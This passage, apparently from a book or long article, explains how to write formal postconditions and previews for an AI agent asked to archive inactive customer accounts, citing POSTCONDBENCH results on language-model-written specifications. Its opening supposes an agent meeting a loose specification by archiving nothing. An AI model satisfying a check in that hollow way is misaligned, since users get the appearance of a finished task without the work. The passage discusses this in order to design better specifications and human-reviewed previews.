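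For each account $a$ that is open at the start, let $\text{used}(a)$ mean that the customer has logged in or ordered in the past 12 months, and let $\text{archived}(a)$ mean that the account is archived at the end. A first attempt at the postcondition might be

$$\text{archived}(a) \Rightarrow \neg\,\text{used}(a)$$

A specification might require that any account the agent archives has been unused for the past 12 months. An agent could satisfy this by archiving nothing. Writing the formal version with "if and only if" ($\Leftrightarrow$) instead of "implies" ($\Rightarrow$) also requires the agent to archive every unused account.

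Experts can also overlook gaps in a specification. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the common elements of two lists, which GPT-4 had written in Dafny, a language for proving programs correct. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an automated test found a fault. The specification required every element in the result to appear in both lists but didn't require the result to include every shared element, so an empty list always passed.

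Software can test a specification for soundness and completeness using sample inputs paired with correct outputs. The specification is sound on the samples if it accepts all the correct outputs. To measure completeness, the software alters the outputs to make them wrong and counts how many the specification rejects. Neither test needs a finished program, so both can run before the agent starts work.

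Here is how three versions of the customer postcondition do on three altered results:

| Altered result | "If archived, then unused" | "Archived if and only if unused" | The same, and nothing else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent archives an active customer | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| The agent leaves an unused account open | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| The agent deletes an archived customer's order history | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

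The third version rejects every altered result, but it can still fail the soundness test. Suppose the user's sample of correct results includes an account that a customer opened last week and hasn't used yet. The user wants to keep it, but the formula requires the agent to archive it, because the account has had no logins or orders in the past 12 months. The condition also needs to say that the account is at least 12 months old:

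$$\text{archived}(a) \Leftrightarrow \text{age}(a) \ge 12 \text{ months} \;\land\; \neg\,\text{used}(a)$$

If 25 of the 380 accounts are new, 355 remain. The soundness test revealed the new accounts only because the sample happened to include one. Writing the formula might also have led someone to wonder about accounts with no login date.

Language models can write such formulas, but they often leave something out. *POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) tested five models on 420 pieces of Python and Java code from 121 open-source projects. A set of postconditions counted as correct if the original code satisfied it in every test. It counted as complete only if it also rejected every deliberately broken version of the code, with an average of about 24 versions per piece.

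| Model | Correct, one attempt | Complete, one attempt | At least one complete set in five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 20.7% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 25.5% | 44.6% |

The standard for completeness is strict, because a set fails if it misses even one broken version. The figures also combine attempts in which the model was given the code, a plain-language description, or both. The gap between correctness and completeness was widest when the model was given only the description. This case is most like a user's request, because no finished program exists yet.

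Zhang and Zhai examined 50 incorrect sets from the two models and found that 54% of the errors came from misusing the specification language and another 34% from requiring behaviour that neither the code nor its description supported. Giving Claude a short guide to the language raised its rate of correct sets to 81.4%, but its rate of complete sets to only 28.3%. In a separate sample of 50 cases where correct postconditions failed to detect a broken version of the program, 78% constrained the returned value too loosely and 16% failed to constrain some other part of the program's state. Forgetting to protect a customer's order history would be a mistake of the second type.

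Translating text into a formal specification works better when people have already written down most of the decisions. Lahiri reports that 3DGen, a system from 2025, turned the published standards for 20 network data formats into formal specifications, then generated programs that provably met them. Those standards describe the formats in detail, whereas a one-line request about customer accounts leaves the model to make far more of the decisions.

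A proof can establish that a program satisfies a formula for every possible input, because both have exact definitions. The user's intention has no such definition, so a proof can't establish that the formula matches it. Writing the intention down formally would only produce a second formula, with the same doubt about whether it was right. Lahiri therefore says that only the user can determine whether a specification is correct.

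Software can prove some useful properties of a formula alone, such as that at least one acceptable result exists. Sample results are also evidence of what the user intends, because each one records a decision about a real case. However, many different formulas fit any finite set of samples. For example, the improved customer formula passes every test so far but still allows the agent to archive a customer who owes money.

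### Previewing the changes

A preview lists the changes the agent is about to make and the objects they affect. To produce it, the agent carries out every step that only reads data, resolves each phrase to identifiers, works out the changes, and stops before making them. Many command-line tools have a similar "dry run" option, which reports what a command would do without doing it.

For the customer accounts, a useful preview might be:

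| Part of the preview | Content |
|---|---|
| Accounts to archive | 355 of 2,000, with customer numbers and dates of last login and order |
| Changes to each account | Status becomes "archived", and the customer can no longer sign in |
| Left unchanged | Orders, invoices and contact details |
| Open business | Four of the accounts have unpaid invoices |

The last line reveals a problem that the other checks missed. Customers sign in to pay their invoices, so archiving these four accounts would stop their owners from paying. The user adds an instruction to leave accounts with unpaid invoices open. Nobody needed to foresee this problem when writing the original instruction, because the preview showed the consequence to someone who could recognise it.

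A bare list of 355 names would probably not have helped. If the user read 20 entries chosen at random, the chance of seeing at least one of the four would be

$$1 - \frac{\binom{351}{20}}{\binom{355}{20}} \approx 0.21$$

and the user would still have to know that the customer owed money. A preview should therefore put unusual cases first. The agent can find many of them by looking up what else is linked to each record, such as invoices, subscriptions and support requests. This is still a guess about what the user cares about, and a problem with no trace in the company's systems won't appear. A sales manager may have promised a customer by phone that the account would stay open.

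A plan in general terms is much less useful than a list of effects. A plan such as "Find the inactive accounts, then archive them" only repeats the instruction. In a programming task from *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026), any signed-in user can view every paper on a website, and the developer has to restrict access. A plan to "add a permission check" omits the main decision, which is who should be able to see what. A table of which users could open which papers before and after the change would show that decision.

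If two readings remain plausible, the agent can preview both. *Beyond Conversations* (2026) describes a system for editing shapes in virtual reality by voice. In one version, when the model rates a command as very ambiguous, the system displays a clarifying question with several graphical previews below it. A user who doesn't know the technical name for a change can choose it by appearance. For the accounts, the agent could show two lists with different totals and let the user choose between them.

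The preview has to come from the same code that will make the changes. In the case of the 48,000 deleted files, a list of the ordinary files in the old test copy would have looked harmless. A dry run of the actual script, including how it handles links, would have shown a far higher total, which the user would probably have noticed without reading any file names.

An agent can't preview effects that depend on events that haven't happened yet. It can show the email it will send but not the customer's reply. In a long task, later steps may depend on the results of earlier ones, so the agent may need to show a preview at each stage. Too many previews would encourage users to approve them without reading, so it makes sense to save previews for steps that are hard to undo.

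The data can also change between approval and action. The user's approval should apply to the customer numbers on the list, not to the query that produced it, because running the query again the next morning might select accounts that the user never saw. The agent should also recheck each account just before archiving it, much as some editing tools will not change a file that has changed since they read it. If a customer logs in after the user approves the list, the agent should leave that account open and tell the user why.
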